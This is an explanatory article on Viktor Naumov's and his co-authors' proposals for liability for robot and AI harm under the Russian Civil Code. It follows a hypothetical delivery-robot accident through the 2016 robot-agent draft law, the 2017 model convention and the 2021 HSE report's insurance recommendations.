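# Viktor Naumov's proposals on liability for harm caused by robots and AI

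## Who pays for a robot accident under the Russian Civil Code

Viktor Naumov is a Russian technology lawyer and legal scholar who, with several co-authors, has proposed rules on who should pay when a robot or other autonomous system causes harm. In 2017 he was a partner at the international law firm Dentons, where he ran the Russian practice in intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications. He was also an associate professor at St Petersburg State University and a senior researcher in information law at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In 2016 he wrote a draft amendment to the Russian Civil Code with Vladislav Arkhipov, a legal theorist at St Petersburg State University and a colleague at Dentons. In 2017 he worked on a model convention on robotics with Andrey Neznamov, a legal scholar who also works on AI regulation. In 2021 he co-led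 the team that produced a report of the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university.

Russia had no robot statute, but the general rules on harm in its Civil Code already determine who pays for most accidents. Naumov's proposals started from a stronger claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context* (2017), Arkhipov and Naumov wrote that no law dealt with responsibility for what robots do or fail to do, and that it would be too late to regulate once the problem had become widespread. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019) compared Russian and American law and found the rules surprisingly alike. In both countries, people normally have to pay only if they were at fault, but the exceptions, under which someone who behaved reasonably pays anyway, matter most for robots.

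In a hypothetical case, a company owns a delivery robot worth 600,000 roubles and leases it to an operator, which runs it day to day. The software developer, a separate firm from the robot's manufacturer, sends out a faulty update. The robot knocks down a pedestrian who has done nothing wrong and causes harm of 3 million roubles, five times its own value. The owner, the operator, the developer or the manufacturer might have to pay.

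### Fault, and who has to prove it

Under article 1064 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation* (1996), as amended to April 2023, whoever causes harm to a person or property must compensate it in full. Liability is based on fault, so defendants can avoid it by proving that the harm happened through no fault of their own. The victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. For the standard of care, Smith and Neznamov cite the Code's general provision on broken obligations, under which a person is not at fault if they took all the measures that the required degree of care called for.

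Article 1064 also allows two exceptions. A statute may require someone to pay regardless of fault, which is strict liability, or to pay for harm that another person caused. Both exceptions can apply when a machine is dangerous enough.

### Sources of increased danger

Article 1079 applies to people and companies whose activity is unusually hazardous to those around them. The Russian term for such an activity or object is "source of increased danger". The article's examples include vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, nuclear power, explosives, strong poisons and building work. Bidyanova (2023) notes that the list is only illustrative. Algazin and Koryuchina (2023), in *The Legal Concept of "Source of Increased Danger"*, complain that the law still doesn't define the term after a century of argument among scholars. Judges rely on their own conviction, and their decisions conflict.

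The Supreme Court defines a source of increased danger loosely. Under paragraph 18 of Plenum ruling No. 1 of 26 January 2010 (the Plenum is the full assembly of the court's judges), it is any activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it, including the use, transport or storage of objects with the same property. A court may extend the category beyond the examples in article 1079 if an object's special properties justify it. The harm must also result from those properties. If a passenger opens the door of a parked car and hits someone walking past, the harm does not result from what makes cars dangerous, so article 1064 applies as usual. Ogorodnikova (2022), in *Features of the Civil Liability of the Possessor of a Source of Increased Danger*, traces the definition to a 1986 ruling of the Supreme Court of the USSR. Arkhipov and Naumov used the definition's key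 phrase in their 2016 draft.

Under article 1079, the possessor (*vladelets*) pays, meaning whoever lawfully holds and uses the thing. English translations of the Code often use "owner", which is misleading because the possessor can be an owner who uses the thing, but also a tenant under a lease or someone driving another person's car under a power of attorney. The rule makes sense if the aim is to put the cost on whoever controls the risk at the time. The operator of a leased robot, rather than a leasing company in another city, decides whether it goes out on an icy morning.

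A possessor can avoid liability on only a few grounds. One is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event that nobody could have prevented. Another is the victim's intent, as when someone throws himself under the wheels. If the possessor proves that the thing left his possession through someone else's unlawful act, the thief pays instead. But a possessor who was at fault in losing it, say by leaving the robot unlocked overnight, may have to pay alongside the thief. The Chelyabinsk regional court held in 2014 that the two then pay in proportion to their fault. This defence easily covers a stolen robot but does not obviously cover a hacked one, because the rule is about possession and a hacked robot may never leave the operator's route while a stranger controls it.

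Under article 1083, gross negligence by the victim reduces the compensation, and if the possessor was blameless, a court may refuse compensation for damaged property altogether. The court may not refuse compensation for injury or death, or reduce the part that covers treatment, care and similar expenses. A pedestrian who walked into the robot's path while looking at a phone might therefore receive less compensation for lost earnings, but not for hospital treatment.

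Blaming a third party is the defence that matters for robots, because the operator will want to blame the developer. A case that Algazin and Koryuchina discuss suggests it would fail. In December 1996 a pedestrian ran into the road near a bus stop. The driver of a KAMAZ lorry swerved to avoid her, crossed into the oncoming lane and hit a car, killing a passenger. Neither driver had broken the law. The courts still held both sides jointly liable to the passenger's parents, because the death resulted from a collision between two sources of increased danger. They did not accept the pedestrian's behaviour as force majeure. The parents received the burial costs of 2,170 roubles and 52 kopecks, and the district court awarded each of them 15,000 roubles for moral damage, the Russian term for physical and mental suffering.

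Algazin and Koryuchina think this was unjust to the lorry driver and point out that European tort law lets third-party conduct exclude or limit strict liability. They have a point about the driver, but shifting the whole loss to the pedestrian would have left the parents, who were least able to do anything about the danger, with only a claim against a private individual who may have had no money.

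### The operator's bill

If a court treats the delivery robot as a source of increased danger, the operator owes the pedestrian 3 million roubles because it possesses the robot under the lease, and the owner owes nothing. The pedestrian must prove the injury, its cost and that the robot caused it, but doesn't need to know why the robot malfunctioned. Installing the update in good faith doesn't release the operator from liability, because the faulty update was neither force majeure nor a theft.

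The pedestrian can also claim for moral damage. Under article 1100, that claim succeeds regardless of fault when a source of increased danger injures someone. Under article 1072, a policyholder pays whatever the insurance does not cover, so an operator with cover of 1 million roubles would still have to pay the remaining 2 million.

The operator may then try to recover the money from the developer. Article 1081 gives anyone who has compensated harm caused by another person a recourse claim, which is a right to recover the payment from that person. A successful claim would return the full 3 million, but it may well fail, because the operator has to trace the collision to the update and the developer can answer that it tested the software properly. A contract between the two may help, because a business that breaks a contract is generally liable without fault, though Smith and Neznamov note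 that Russian law also permits some limits on contractual damages. If the developer is bankrupt, the operator bears the loss. Article 1079 therefore settles who pays the pedestrian but leaves a second dispute between the firms, which requires proof of what went wrong inside the software.

The pedestrian might prefer to sue both firms. Under article 1080, people who cause harm jointly are jointly liable, so the victim may collect the whole sum from any of them. At the victim's request, a court may instead divide the debt into shares. Whoever pays the victim can then recover from the others in proportion to their fault. If nobody can determine the degree of fault, they split the sum equally, so two firms would bear 1.5 million roubles each. It is not clear that the operator and the developer caused this harm "jointly", since one released bad code and the other, unaware of this, sent the robot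 out. The position is clearer when two dangerous machines are involved. If the robot had swerved into a car and the car had struck the pedestrian, the possessors of both would be jointly liable under article 1079 itself, as in the lorry case.

### If the robot is not a source of increased danger

Who pays depends on how the court classifies the robot, and the law is unclear on this. According to Algazin and Koryuchina, new kinds of transport run for some time without a clear legal status, and when they hurt someone, courts apply article 1064 rather than the strict liability rule. Courts already treat electric scooters as sources of increased danger, but Algazin and Koryuchina regard the question as open for driverless vehicles, Segways and hoverboards.

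There is a decent argument that the robot qualifies as a source of increased danger. It is a moving machine that shares the pavement with people, and "people cannot fully control it" is close to a definition of autonomy. But the Supreme Court's test also includes a raised likelihood of harm. An operator could say that a light machine at walking pace is no more dangerous than a shopping trolley, and that a scooter is a poor comparison because it carries an adult at speed. That argument would be harder to make if a faulty update sent the robot into someone and caused 3 million roubles of harm, though strictly the test concerns the activity in general rather than a single accident.

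Algazin and Koryuchina want Parliament to define "source of danger" in a separate statute. They prefer to treat the whole situation as the source of danger, including the place, the lighting, the weather and the conduct of everyone involved. That would fit robots in one way, since the same machine is riskier on a crowded icy street than in an empty yard. But operators and insurers would find it harder to know in advance which rule applies, which is the uncertainty Algazin and Koryuchina object to.

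Nikolay Arkhiereev, who chairs the commercial court of the Republic of Bashkortostan, argues in *Civil Liability for Harm Caused by the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts can apply the strict liability rules on sources of increased danger to AI. He considers this a stopgap, because such systems act on their own and their algorithms are unpredictable. Unpredictability alone is an odd reason for doubt, since article 1079 applies to things that people cannot fully control. A better reason is that he lists several people who might be liable, including the creator and seller of the program, the firm that maintains the machine and the person who uses it. Article 1079 holds only the possessor liable and leaves the rest to recourse claims.

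If the court decides that the robot is an ordinary object, the pedestrian must again rely on article 1064 and prove the harm, its amount, and that a particular defendant caused it. A claim against the operator looks weak, because the operator is not at fault and pays nothing if it can show that it maintained the robot, installed the update as supplied and had no warning of a defect. The owner has an even easier defence, because it only leased out a working machine.

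That leaves the developer, and here the presumption of fault helps the pedestrian. Once the pedestrian has linked the update to the collision, the developer has to prove that it was careful, and it is liable for its employees' mistakes under article 1068. But to show that link, the pedestrian needs software records that the developer holds. An American claimant could use discovery, the pre-trial procedure for demanding documents from an opponent. Smith and Neznamov describe the Russian equivalent as an inexpensive formality, in which a party may hold evidence back until a more convenient moment. If the pedestrian can't explain what the robot's software did, the claim may fail before the court considers whether the developer was careful. The special rule on moral damage without fault doesn't apply here either.

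### Product liability and the consumer limit

The Code's rules on defective goods also seem well suited to harm caused by a defective robot. Under articles 1095 to 1098, the seller or manufacturer pays for the harm the goods cause, regardless of fault. The victim may choose which of the two to sue and need not have bought anything from either. The time limit is the product's official service life, or ten years from production if it has none. The defences are force majeure and the consumer's failure to follow the rules for using or storing the goods.

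The pedestrian can't use it, because these articles apply only where someone acquired the goods for consumption and not for business, and the robot was a commercial asset. Only the purpose of the purchase matters, not the victim's own position. If a family had bought the same robot to fetch its shopping and the same update had caused the accident, the pedestrian could have sued the manufacturer or the seller without any dispute over whether they had taken care. It is hard to see why the pedestrian should have fewer rights because the robot was working for a company. The explanation is historical. Kratenko (2022) recounts in *The Institution of Liability for Harm Caused by Defective Products in Russian Legislation* that the rules began in the consumer protection law of 1992 and later moved into the Civil Code.

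Even the family's claim would be a new kind of case. Kratenko finds that Russian courts mostly see manufacturing defects, such as impurities in a medicine, and that Russian scholars have hardly discussed design defects. A bad update is closer to a design defect, because every robot that receives it has the same flaw. The developer is also difficult to sue, because articles 1095 and 1096 name sellers, manufacturers and providers of works or services, and a firm that only writes the software has to fit one of those descriptions. Kratenko's main concern, however, is fairness to defendants. He thinks the short list of defences, drawn up without autonomous goods in mind, may be unfair to manufacturers, and he objects to making a seller with no influence over production liable on the same terms as the manufacturer.

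## The 2016 draft law: robots with their own property and limited liability for owners

In December 2016, Arkhipov and Naumov, working at Dentons, drafted amendments to the Civil Code that would have let some robots hold property and pay their own debts. According to Dentons (2017), the client was Grishin Robotics, the investment fund of Dmitry Grishin, who also chaired the internet company Mail.ru Group. Press reports presented the draft as more significant than Arkhipov and Naumov did. EWDN's *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation* (2017) credited it to Grishin himself, and The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that the government aimed to enact it early the next year.

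Arkhipov and Naumov printed the full text in their 2017 article and called it a starting point for discussion. They deliberately limited it to a simplified set of Civil Code amendments, and planned a separate statute on robotics and changes to other branches of law for later. The draft therefore leaves much to future legislation, such as how the state would keep its register of robots, but its liability rules are complete enough to apply to an accident.

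### How a robot becomes a robot-agent

The draft defines a robot as a device that can act, choose its actions and assess their consequences using information from its surroundings, "without full human control". Most robots would remain ordinary property. The proposed article 127.1 would create a category, the robot-agent, for robots whose design suits them to civil dealings such as buying and selling, and whose owners want to use them that way.

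A robot becomes a robot-agent in two steps. The manufacturer enters the model, though not each machine, in a state register, and the owner then publicly declares that the robot has started to operate as a robot-agent. Registration is voluntary. Until both steps are complete, the law treats whatever the robot does as an act of its possessor. Afterwards the robot has separate property, is liable for its debts with that property, and can acquire rights and duties in its own name. If the model is later no longer on the register, the owner becomes liable to third parties for what the robot does.

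The draft law gives robot-agents a narrow legal personality. The government decides which kinds of activity they may engage in, and only a human or corporate owner can represent one in court. Each robot-agent must also have an emergency function that calls in a person when the robot cannot resolve a legal dispute itself. Once someone uses this function, the robot stops dealing with them until its owner or possessor steps in.

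The draft covers a program only if it belongs to a separate device built to act autonomously, so stand-alone software such as a trading algorithm or a chatbot can't be a robot-agent. The delivery robot's software is covered because it runs a physical machine. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018), in *Could Robot Be a Legal Subject?*, nevertheless took robot-agents to be fairly simple computer programs of a kind that businesses had used for decades. That is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of stand-alone software, though they were right that the draft is mostly about transactions.

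### Who pays under article 127.3

Under paragraph 1 of the proposed article 127.3, the owner and the possessor of a robot-agent are liable for its actions only up to the value of the property that they own and have handed over to it. For example, if a shop gives a robot-agent 50,000 roubles and the robot orders stock for 200,000 in its own name, the supplier can collect 50,000 and has no claim on the shop for the rest.

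Paragraph 2 covers liability that comes from the robot's nature as a thing, including liability for harm it causes as a source of increased danger. In these cases the possessor pays under the existing article 1079. The draft does not expressly lift the cap for them, but article 1079 has no cap, and applying it would achieve little if the possessor's liability were still limited to what is in the robot's account.

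In both situations, paragraph 3 frees owners and possessors from liability if they prove that it arose from the actions of whoever developed, manufactured or maintained the robot. Under paragraph 4, that person is strictly liable unless a statute provides otherwise.

The defence is the biggest change for accident victims, because the possessor of a dangerous machine currently has to pay first and then claim against the software firm.

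### Which robots count as dangerous

The draft also adds a fourth paragraph to article 1079, under which a robot is a source of increased danger if its design or the settings of its information system make its actions more likely to cause harm, because people cannot fully control it. Most of this test comes from the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling, but the draft applies it to the individual machine and its software rather than to an activity.

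The draft borrows the court's phrase about the lack of full human control, but it already defines a robot by the same idea, so this part of the test excludes almost nothing. A robot's status therefore depends on whether it makes harm more likely, which was already uncertain for a slow delivery robot. The reference to software settings may help the pedestrian a little, because a harmless robot could become a source of increased danger after a bad update, and the operator could then no longer rely on how safe such machines usually are.

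For the purposes of article 1079, robot-agents normally count as property, except when they possess another robot-agent. The possessing robot-agent is then strictly liable for harm the other causes as a dangerous thing. This gives a possessor a way to avoid full liability. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot also has a dispatching robot, which takes over the lease. The dispatcher now owes the pedestrian the whole 3 million roubles but can pay only from its own property, while the operator is liable only up to what it gave the dispatcher. A company could therefore limit what victims can recover from it by making a robot with almost no property the possessor. The government could prevent this by restricting what robot-agents may do, but the draft does not require it to.

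Article 1079 also does not apply when a robot-agent makes contracts in its own name. This makes sense when the robot fails to pay for stock, which is not a hazardous activity. The wording does not settle whether the exception also applies when the robot runs over a customer who has bought a parcel from it. A court could read the exception as covering only the contract, so that Article 1079 would still apply to the injury.

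### The delivery robot under the draft

Suppose that, in the accident, the manufacturer has registered the robot's model, the owner has made the public declaration, and the court treats the robot as a source of increased danger. The operator leases the robot, so it is the possessor and the natural first defendant. But under these rules it owes nothing if it proves that the faulty update caused the collision. The developer owes the full 3 million roubles, however carefully it tested the code.

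The table compares outcomes under the draft and under current law, depending on whether the robot is dangerous, whether anyone can prove the cause of the harm, and whether the developer can pay.

| Situation | Current law | 2016 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous robot, update proved to be the cause, developer can pay | Operator pays 3 million and may try to recover it from the developer | Developer pays 3 million |
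| The same, but the developer has only 500,000 roubles | Operator pays 3 million | Pedestrian gets 500,000 |
| Dangerous robot, nobody can prove why it malfunctioned | Operator pays 3 million | Operator pays 3 million |
| Robot not dangerous, update proved to be the cause | Developer pays unless it proves that it took care | Developer pays 3 million regardless of fault |
| Robot not dangerous, nobody can prove why it malfunctioned | Operator pays nothing if it took care | Owner and operator probably pay, but only up to the property they gave the robot |

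The draft would help the pedestrian most when the robot is not dangerous enough for article 1079 to apply. The developer could no longer avoid liability by showing that it had tested the update properly, and it would not matter that the robot was a business asset. The draft also expressly names developers, unlike the Code's rules on defective goods.

In the last case in the table, the amount depends on whether the robot's own value, 600,000 roubles, counts as part of the property handed over to it. The draft does not specify this, and it is odd to describe a machine as property handed over to itself. If the value counts, the leasing company that owns the robot could have to pay up to 600,000, leaving the pedestrian 2.4 million short. If it doesn't count and the robot holds only 20,000 roubles for charging fees, the pedestrian gets 20,000, since no provision sets a minimum.

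When the robot is dangerous, the new defence mostly disadvantages the pedestrian. They might sue the operator, lose because the operator proves that the update caused the accident, and then have to sue the developer. Suing both at the start would reduce that risk. The operator also has to prove the cause and must pay if it can't, which helps the pedestrian because the operator is the one that runs the robot and deals with the developer.

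None of this helps if the developer has no money. A small software firm can send an update to thousands of machines and have few assets. If such a firm goes bankrupt, under the draft the pedestrian bears the loss instead of the operator. Insurance could have covered the gap, but the draft has no insurance rule for developers or anyone else.

The defence has some merit. The operator didn't write the update and probably couldn't have checked it, and making the developer pay puts the cost on the firm that can fix the code. But the draft could have achieved this without involving the pedestrian, by keeping the operator liable to the victim and giving the operator a strict recourse claim against the developer. The developer would still have borne the final cost. If the developer became insolvent, the loss would have fallen on the operator, a business that chose its supplier and could have insured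 itself, rather than on the pedestrian.

Strangely, the pedestrian's rights also depend on whether the robot is registered. If the manufacturer never registers the model, the chapter on robot-agents does not apply, so the operator has no new defence and the developer has no strict liability. Two identical robots could hit two people, and one victim would have a claim against the operator while the other had to pursue the developer, because of a declaration that neither victim had heard of.

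### The comparison with companies

Arkhipov and Naumov modelled the robot-agent on the company. They drew on the theory that a legal entity is a fiction created by the legal order, which lets a company own things, make contracts and go bankrupt even though it has no mind or body. Under the draft, a person manages a robot-agent by changing its software settings, and the rules on a company's highest governing body may apply to that person by analogy. Arkhipov and Naumov conceded that legal personality for robots was probably not yet a pressing practical question.

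In other work, Arkhipov and Naumov seem to have set a stricter standard for legal personality. Amelin, Channov and colleagues (2022) report in *Transformation of Legal Personality* that the two considered emotions essential to it, by which they meant an ability to experience rights and duties as linked. A robot-agent would not have to meet that standard under the draft, which requires only a suitable design, a registered model and a declaration by the owner. This makes sense if Arkhipov and Naumov saw the status as a legal convenience.

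Gadzhiev, then a judge of the Constitutional Court, and Voinikanis gave the idea a fuller defence. In Roman law *persona* originally meant a mask, and they argue that legal personality is still a role that the law assigns for a purpose. Indian courts have recognised temple idols as legal persons and, in 2000, did the same for the Sikh holy book. In the early twentieth century some countries treated ships as legal persons, which gave the law a way to control the ships' owners.

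Their practical argument concerns a drone that learns from experience and injures someone. The manufacturer should pay if the software was defective, and the owner should pay if they trained the drone badly. But the drone may have learned the behaviour in a way that nobody can trace to either of them. In that case, a robot with its own money could still compensate the victim. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis add that if the robot cannot pay for the harm, the need to make it a legal person becomes doubtful.

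Amelin and colleagues propose a way to meet that condition. Each robot, or each series of robots, would have its own compensation fund, sized according to the robot's physical features, software and uses. The manufacturer or owner would have to pay into the fund before the robot could operate and top it up after every payout. If the delivery robot had a fund of 3 million roubles, the pedestrian could collect without first finding out whose mistake caused the accident. The 2016 draft gives the robot property but does not require anyone to put enough into it.

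### Sukhanov's objection and the robot's property

Many objections to legal personality for robots are about what robots lack. Uvarkin (2026), in *Autonomy of the Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that only a being with an autonomous will and its own aims and interests can be a subject of law, and that skill at solving problems is not enough. This argument has some force against giving robots rights for their own sake, but less against the draft law, which treats personality as a device for organising debts. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis would answer that temple idols have been recognised as legal persons even though they have no will.

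Yevgeny Sukhanov, a civil lawyer at Moscow State University, makes a more awkward objection, because he accepts the comparison with companies. In *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization*, Sukhanov (2026) argues that having one's own property is what matters in civil law, because only someone with property can answer for debts. The law can treat a company as a person because its founders set aside assets for its creditors. AI has no property, so Sukhanov considers its legal personality impossible in principle. He suspects that such proposals stem from developers' and operators' wish to shift their liability onto the machine.

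Sukhanov was writing about AI in general, and the first half of his argument doesn't quite fit the 2016 draft. Arkhipov and Naumov saw that a robot without assets couldn't meet any liability, so they gave the robot-agent separate property. But the draft is inconsistent about whose property it is. Under article 127.1, the robot has it and pays its debts with it. Under article 127.3, it consists of things that the owner or possessor still owns and has let the robot hold or use. In that case, if the operator went bankrupt, its other creditors might claim the robot's money. Shareholders' creditors can't claim a company's assets, which is much of what makes a company reliable to deal with, and a robot's creditors would need the same protection.

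Sukhanov's suspicion about motives is harder to judge. For most injuries, the draft does not let businesses use the robot to avoid liability, since the possessor of a dangerous robot pays under article 1079 and a developer who caused the accident pays regardless of fault. The cap on owners' liability mainly protects them against contract debts, where the other party, unlike a pedestrian, can at least ask how much money the robot has before dealing with it. But if the robot falls outside article 1079, or its possessor is a second robot-agent, the cap also limits what injured people can recover from the owner, and Sukhanov's worry is justified in those cases.

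Similar fears arose in Europe. In February 2017, two months after the draft, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons". One member, Gilles Lebreton, objected in the debate that this would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility. Anisimov (2026) reports in *Legal Personality of Robots* that the Parliament reversed its position in 2020 and that no country has since given robots legal personality. He warns that a robot without assets would become a "digital scapegoat", and he prefers compulsory insurance and a presumption that the manufacturer was at fault.

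Fedoruk (2024) also asks whether "quasi-subjects" and similar inventions are needed or whether existing liability law is enough, in a doctoral dissertation supervised at St Petersburg State University by Arkhipov, who co-wrote the draft. Naumov had already moved in the same direction by the Higher School of Economics report of 2021, in which the team he co-led went back to treating people and companies as the defendants.

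## From 2017 to 2021: liability in proportion to control, and compulsory insurance

In November 2017 Naumov and Neznamov published the *Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, 42 articles of common rules for anyone who makes, owns or uses robots. Article 29 kept the idea of the robot-agent by letting robots act as persons in their own right where national law expressly allowed it. A spokesperson for Robopravo, the research centre Naumov and Neznamov had founded earlier that year, told the news outlet RBC that the 2016 draft had prompted the convention but that the two hardly overlapped. In Realnoe Vremya's *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Neznamov described the convention as a collection of existing proposals, from Isaac Asimov's to those of European parliamentarians, and did not expect the United Nations to accept it unchanged.

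Article 13 of the convention requires everyone involved to treat a robot as dangerous if its design and purpose make it capable of serious or fatal harm, as with medical robots or highly automated vehicles. Article 31 requires developers, researchers and their funders to assume that any AI technology is dangerous to people until someone proves otherwise. These presumptions concern how carefully people should build and run such systems. They would not make the delivery robot a source of increased danger under the Civil Code, so they would not make its operator strictly liable.

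Article 16 requires a "black box" that constantly records the robot's operating conditions and everything it does. Article 17 requires a "red button", an emergency stop, on robots that physically interact with people and that nobody is directly controlling. After the collision, the black box data might show that the update caused it, and the button raises the question of whether an employee could have stopped the robot in time. But article 16 gives only the authorities and those responsible for the robot access to the data, so the pedestrian would have to go through a court or a regulator.

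Article 28 makes a robot's creators, and anyone else whose actions can affect compliance with the rules, responsible for that compliance unless the law or the circumstances indicate otherwise. In the delivery case, this includes the developer, the manufacturer and the operator. The article provides no method for dividing the 3 million roubles among them, and the convention has no insurance rule.

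### The government's cautious starting point

The Russian government was less wary of the technology. Its *Concept for the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics until 2024*, a policy document approved on 19 August 2020, rejects restrictions imposed merely because someone uses AI, which is close to the opposite of article 31. On liability, the government concluded that the technology was not advanced enough to require radical change. It wanted gradual work on particular points, such as who is liable for highly autonomous systems and whether insurance or compensation funds could pay victims. The black box and the red button reappear under the same names, but only as features that officials might require in some consumer products.

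According to the Concept, the lack of special rules for AI and robots also made insurance either impossible to get or unreasonably expensive. The government wanted to make insurance compulsory in some cases, possibly as an alternative to other regulation. It thought legal and technical standards would have to come first, and that these would also establish how to collect the statistics insurers need to set their rates.

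### What the HSE team surveyed

The Higher School of Economics team started from the government's position. *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents research from 2020 by the university's institute for the law of the digital environment. Naumov led the team with S. A. Chekhovskaya, A. Yu. Braginets and A. V. Mayorov. Liability is one of the paper's five topics. Passages are not credited to individual authors, so the proposals belong to the whole team.

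Much of the chapter on liability is a survey of existing and planned rules. The team found that the great majority of the countries it studied had no special rules on harm caused by AI. Some had liability rules only for highly automated vehicles, and others regulated such vehicles and required insurance but did not address liability. The team considered the European Union's plans the most developed. They would impose strict liability for high-risk systems and fault-based liability for all others.

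The team also listed existing rules that courts could apply to AI, including those on sources of increased danger, defective products, and harm caused by animals, employees or children. A robot resembles an animal because it perceives its surroundings and acts independently of its owner. It resembles a child because others can teach it but can't predict what it will do. The team described these analogies without recommending any. Dmitry Kazantsev of the Russian Chamber of Commerce and Industry repeats most of the list in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) and thinks each approach suits only some uses of AI.

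### Who should pay

The team's own recommendations are principles for future Russian law. "Traditional" legal subjects, meaning people and organisations, should pay for harm, so the robot-agent cannot be a debtor. The main defendant should be whoever bears the risk of operating the system or directly benefits from its use. In the delivery case, the operator meets both tests because it runs the robot and earns the delivery fees. The owner also benefits, through the rent, but less directly.

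Other parties are liable for narrower failings. Users are liable if they choose a technology that doesn't suit the task, or if they break the rules on use, supervision and maintenance. Manufacturers are liable for production defects. Developers and manufacturers must ensure the design fits its purpose, avoid misleading advertising and disclose full information about the system, subject to intellectual property, confidentiality and security.

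Anyone who alters or damages the data or algorithms that a system needs to work properly is liable for the resulting malfunction. This principle covers a hacker more clearly than article 1079 does, because it does not depend on who possesses the robot. It might also cover the developer in the delivery case, whose update altered the algorithm, if the principle includes authorised changes.

The team then adds a general principle that liability should grow with control. Whichever of the developer, manufacturer, owner or user has more control over how the system works than the others should bear more liability. A high degree of autonomy is no reason for developers and manufacturers to pay less.

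The team illustrated the role of control with an accident in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian at night. It reported that Uber had faced no sanctions, while the person supervising the car was under investigation. It concluded that the law may hold a person liable instead of the system's makers if that person had a duty to supervise the system and could have prevented the harm by doing so. The example is a weak basis for a rule on compensation, because investigating one person does not settle who should pay the victim's family. A company that assigns someone to watch a machine that rarely fails also has some control over how well anyone can do that job.

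The team would keep strict liability within its existing limits, applying it where a system qualifies as a source of increased danger and where this suits the nature of the relationship. It offered no new test, so the delivery operator could still argue that a slow robot doesn't qualify. The team pointed out that harm does not necessarily mean the developer was at fault, because people may use a system for tasks or in places the developer had not planned for. This suggests that developers would normally pay only if they were careless, whereas the 2016 draft made them strictly liable.

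### Decisions that nobody programmed

Someone writes a faulty update, but when a system that learns causes harm, it is possible that nobody chose the harmful behaviour. When a party uses ordinary software to make a contract, the team treats the result as that party's will, expressed both by forming the algorithm and by putting the program to use. The team accepts that this works less well for systems that learn, because their final decisions may differ from what their designers set.

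The team is less sure whether such a system could itself be liable. In one passage, it treats AI with its own will and interests as an independent subject of liability and AI without them as an agent, and says the law must define AI's status before liability can be settled. If AI became a subject, its creator and possessor might have subsidiary liability, meaning that they would pay what the AI could not. If AI is only an object, which the team found to be the prevailing view so far, liability should be divided between the stages of its life, from development to disposal. But the team's list of principles assigns liability to people and organisations without first settling AI's status. This is more sensible, because an injured pedestrian needs a defendant who can pay, whatever the robot's status.

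Russian courts had already dealt with a milder version of the problem. The team cites two 2019 district court decisions from Volgograd on sales where software had offered goods at a badly wrong price, such as 1 rouble. One court found no contract because the seller had never meant to sell at that price. The other presumed that the seller had meant it and upheld the sale.

Courts have been firmer with businesses that blame their software. In cases about technical overdrafts, where an account goes below zero because of a processing error, they held that a software error is not force majeure. They also struck down contract terms that absolved a program's user of fault for its errors. In some competition cases, officials who relied entirely on a program were treated as having broken the law intentionally. None of these cases involved a physical injury, but their reasoning would make it hard for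 the delivery operator to argue that the faulty update was outside its responsibility.

### When the robot's records are missing

The team's proposals on evidence are its most useful for victims. It wants systems to give access to operating data that can show what caused an incident and who is responsible. Destroying this data would be an offence, and in some cases a crime. If nobody could access the data, the court would interpret the circumstances in the victim's favour.

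The team's rule would help most where the delivery robot is not a source of increased danger. Under current law, the pedestrian's claim against the developer may fail because the developer holds the software records, but the rule would leave the developer nothing to gain by withholding them. The outcome is less clear when one defendant loses the data and the victim sues another. The operator could reasonably object to losing the case because the developer had deleted its logs.

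The rule also covers only inaccessible data, but even a complete record of a machine-learning system may explain very little. The team notes in its chapter on contracts that access to an algorithm or its data is not enough to make a system accountable.

### Compulsory insurance and the compensation fund

The more people share control of a system, the harder it is to find one wrongdoer. The team therefore thought that looking for one after every accident protected victims poorly, and that compulsory liability insurance would protect them better. Whoever permanently controls the system's use would have to buy the policy. In the delivery case, that is the operator.

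Insurance would be compulsory only for uses with a high risk of damage, to keep down the cost of adopting AI. Elsewhere the team calls a system high-risk if its autonomous actions may go beyond what people could reasonably expect, or if it could do significant harm, given its sector and purpose. A pavement robot might or might not meet that definition. Where insurance is compulsory, a system could not enter the market without it. If the law also requires registration, certification or technical inspection, the system would have to complete those first, and the requirements could not be lower than those for machines under human control.

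Insurers would have to price this cover with almost no history of claims. The team proposed a shared database of insured incidents, and suggested also using live monitoring data, expert opinion and figures from other countries. Since developers may not want to reveal how their systems work, insurers would need ways to assess the risk without full technical details. A cap on payouts would limit insurers' losses while their risk estimates remained poor.

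Systems that change after sale also pose a problem, because they can develop new defects while in use. The team wanted rules on when an insurer may limit its payment because someone unlawfully altered the system. If those rules applied to victims as well as policyholders, a pedestrian hit by a hacked robot could lose the insurance money even though the hacker may be impossible to find.

The compensation fund would help people who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules but cannot obtain it. The team did not specify who would pay into the fund. The fund would back up the insurance system, unlike the funds for individual robots that Amelin and colleagues later proposed. All of this was only a recommendation, and Russia introduced insurance duties for AI in later legislation.

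### The delivery robot with 2 million roubles of cover

Suppose the delivery robot counts as high-risk and the operator's compulsory policy pays at most 2 million roubles. The pedestrian's claim is still for 3 million. If the operator is liable for everything, the insurer pays 2 million and the operator owes the remaining 1 million under article 1072 of the Civil Code. The operator can try to recover that 1 million from the developer. The team does not discuss whether the insurer could also recover its 2 million. If it could not, the firm that caused the accident would avoid most of the cost.

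The result changes if the court divides the debt according to control. Suppose it assigns 70% to the developer and 30% to the operator. The operator's share is 900,000 roubles, which the insurer pays in full, leaving 1.1 million of the cover unused. The developer owes 2.1 million and may have no insurance, because the duty to insure falls on whoever controls the robot's use.

| Who is liable to the pedestrian | Insurer pays | Operator pays | Developer pays | Pedestrian is still owed |
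|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, for the whole sum | 2 million | 1 million | Nothing at first, but the operator may claim against it | Nothing |
| Operator 30%, developer 70% | 900,000 | Nothing | 2.1 million | Nothing |
| The same, but the developer has only 500,000 | 900,000 | Nothing | 500,000 | 1.6 million, which the fund might pay |
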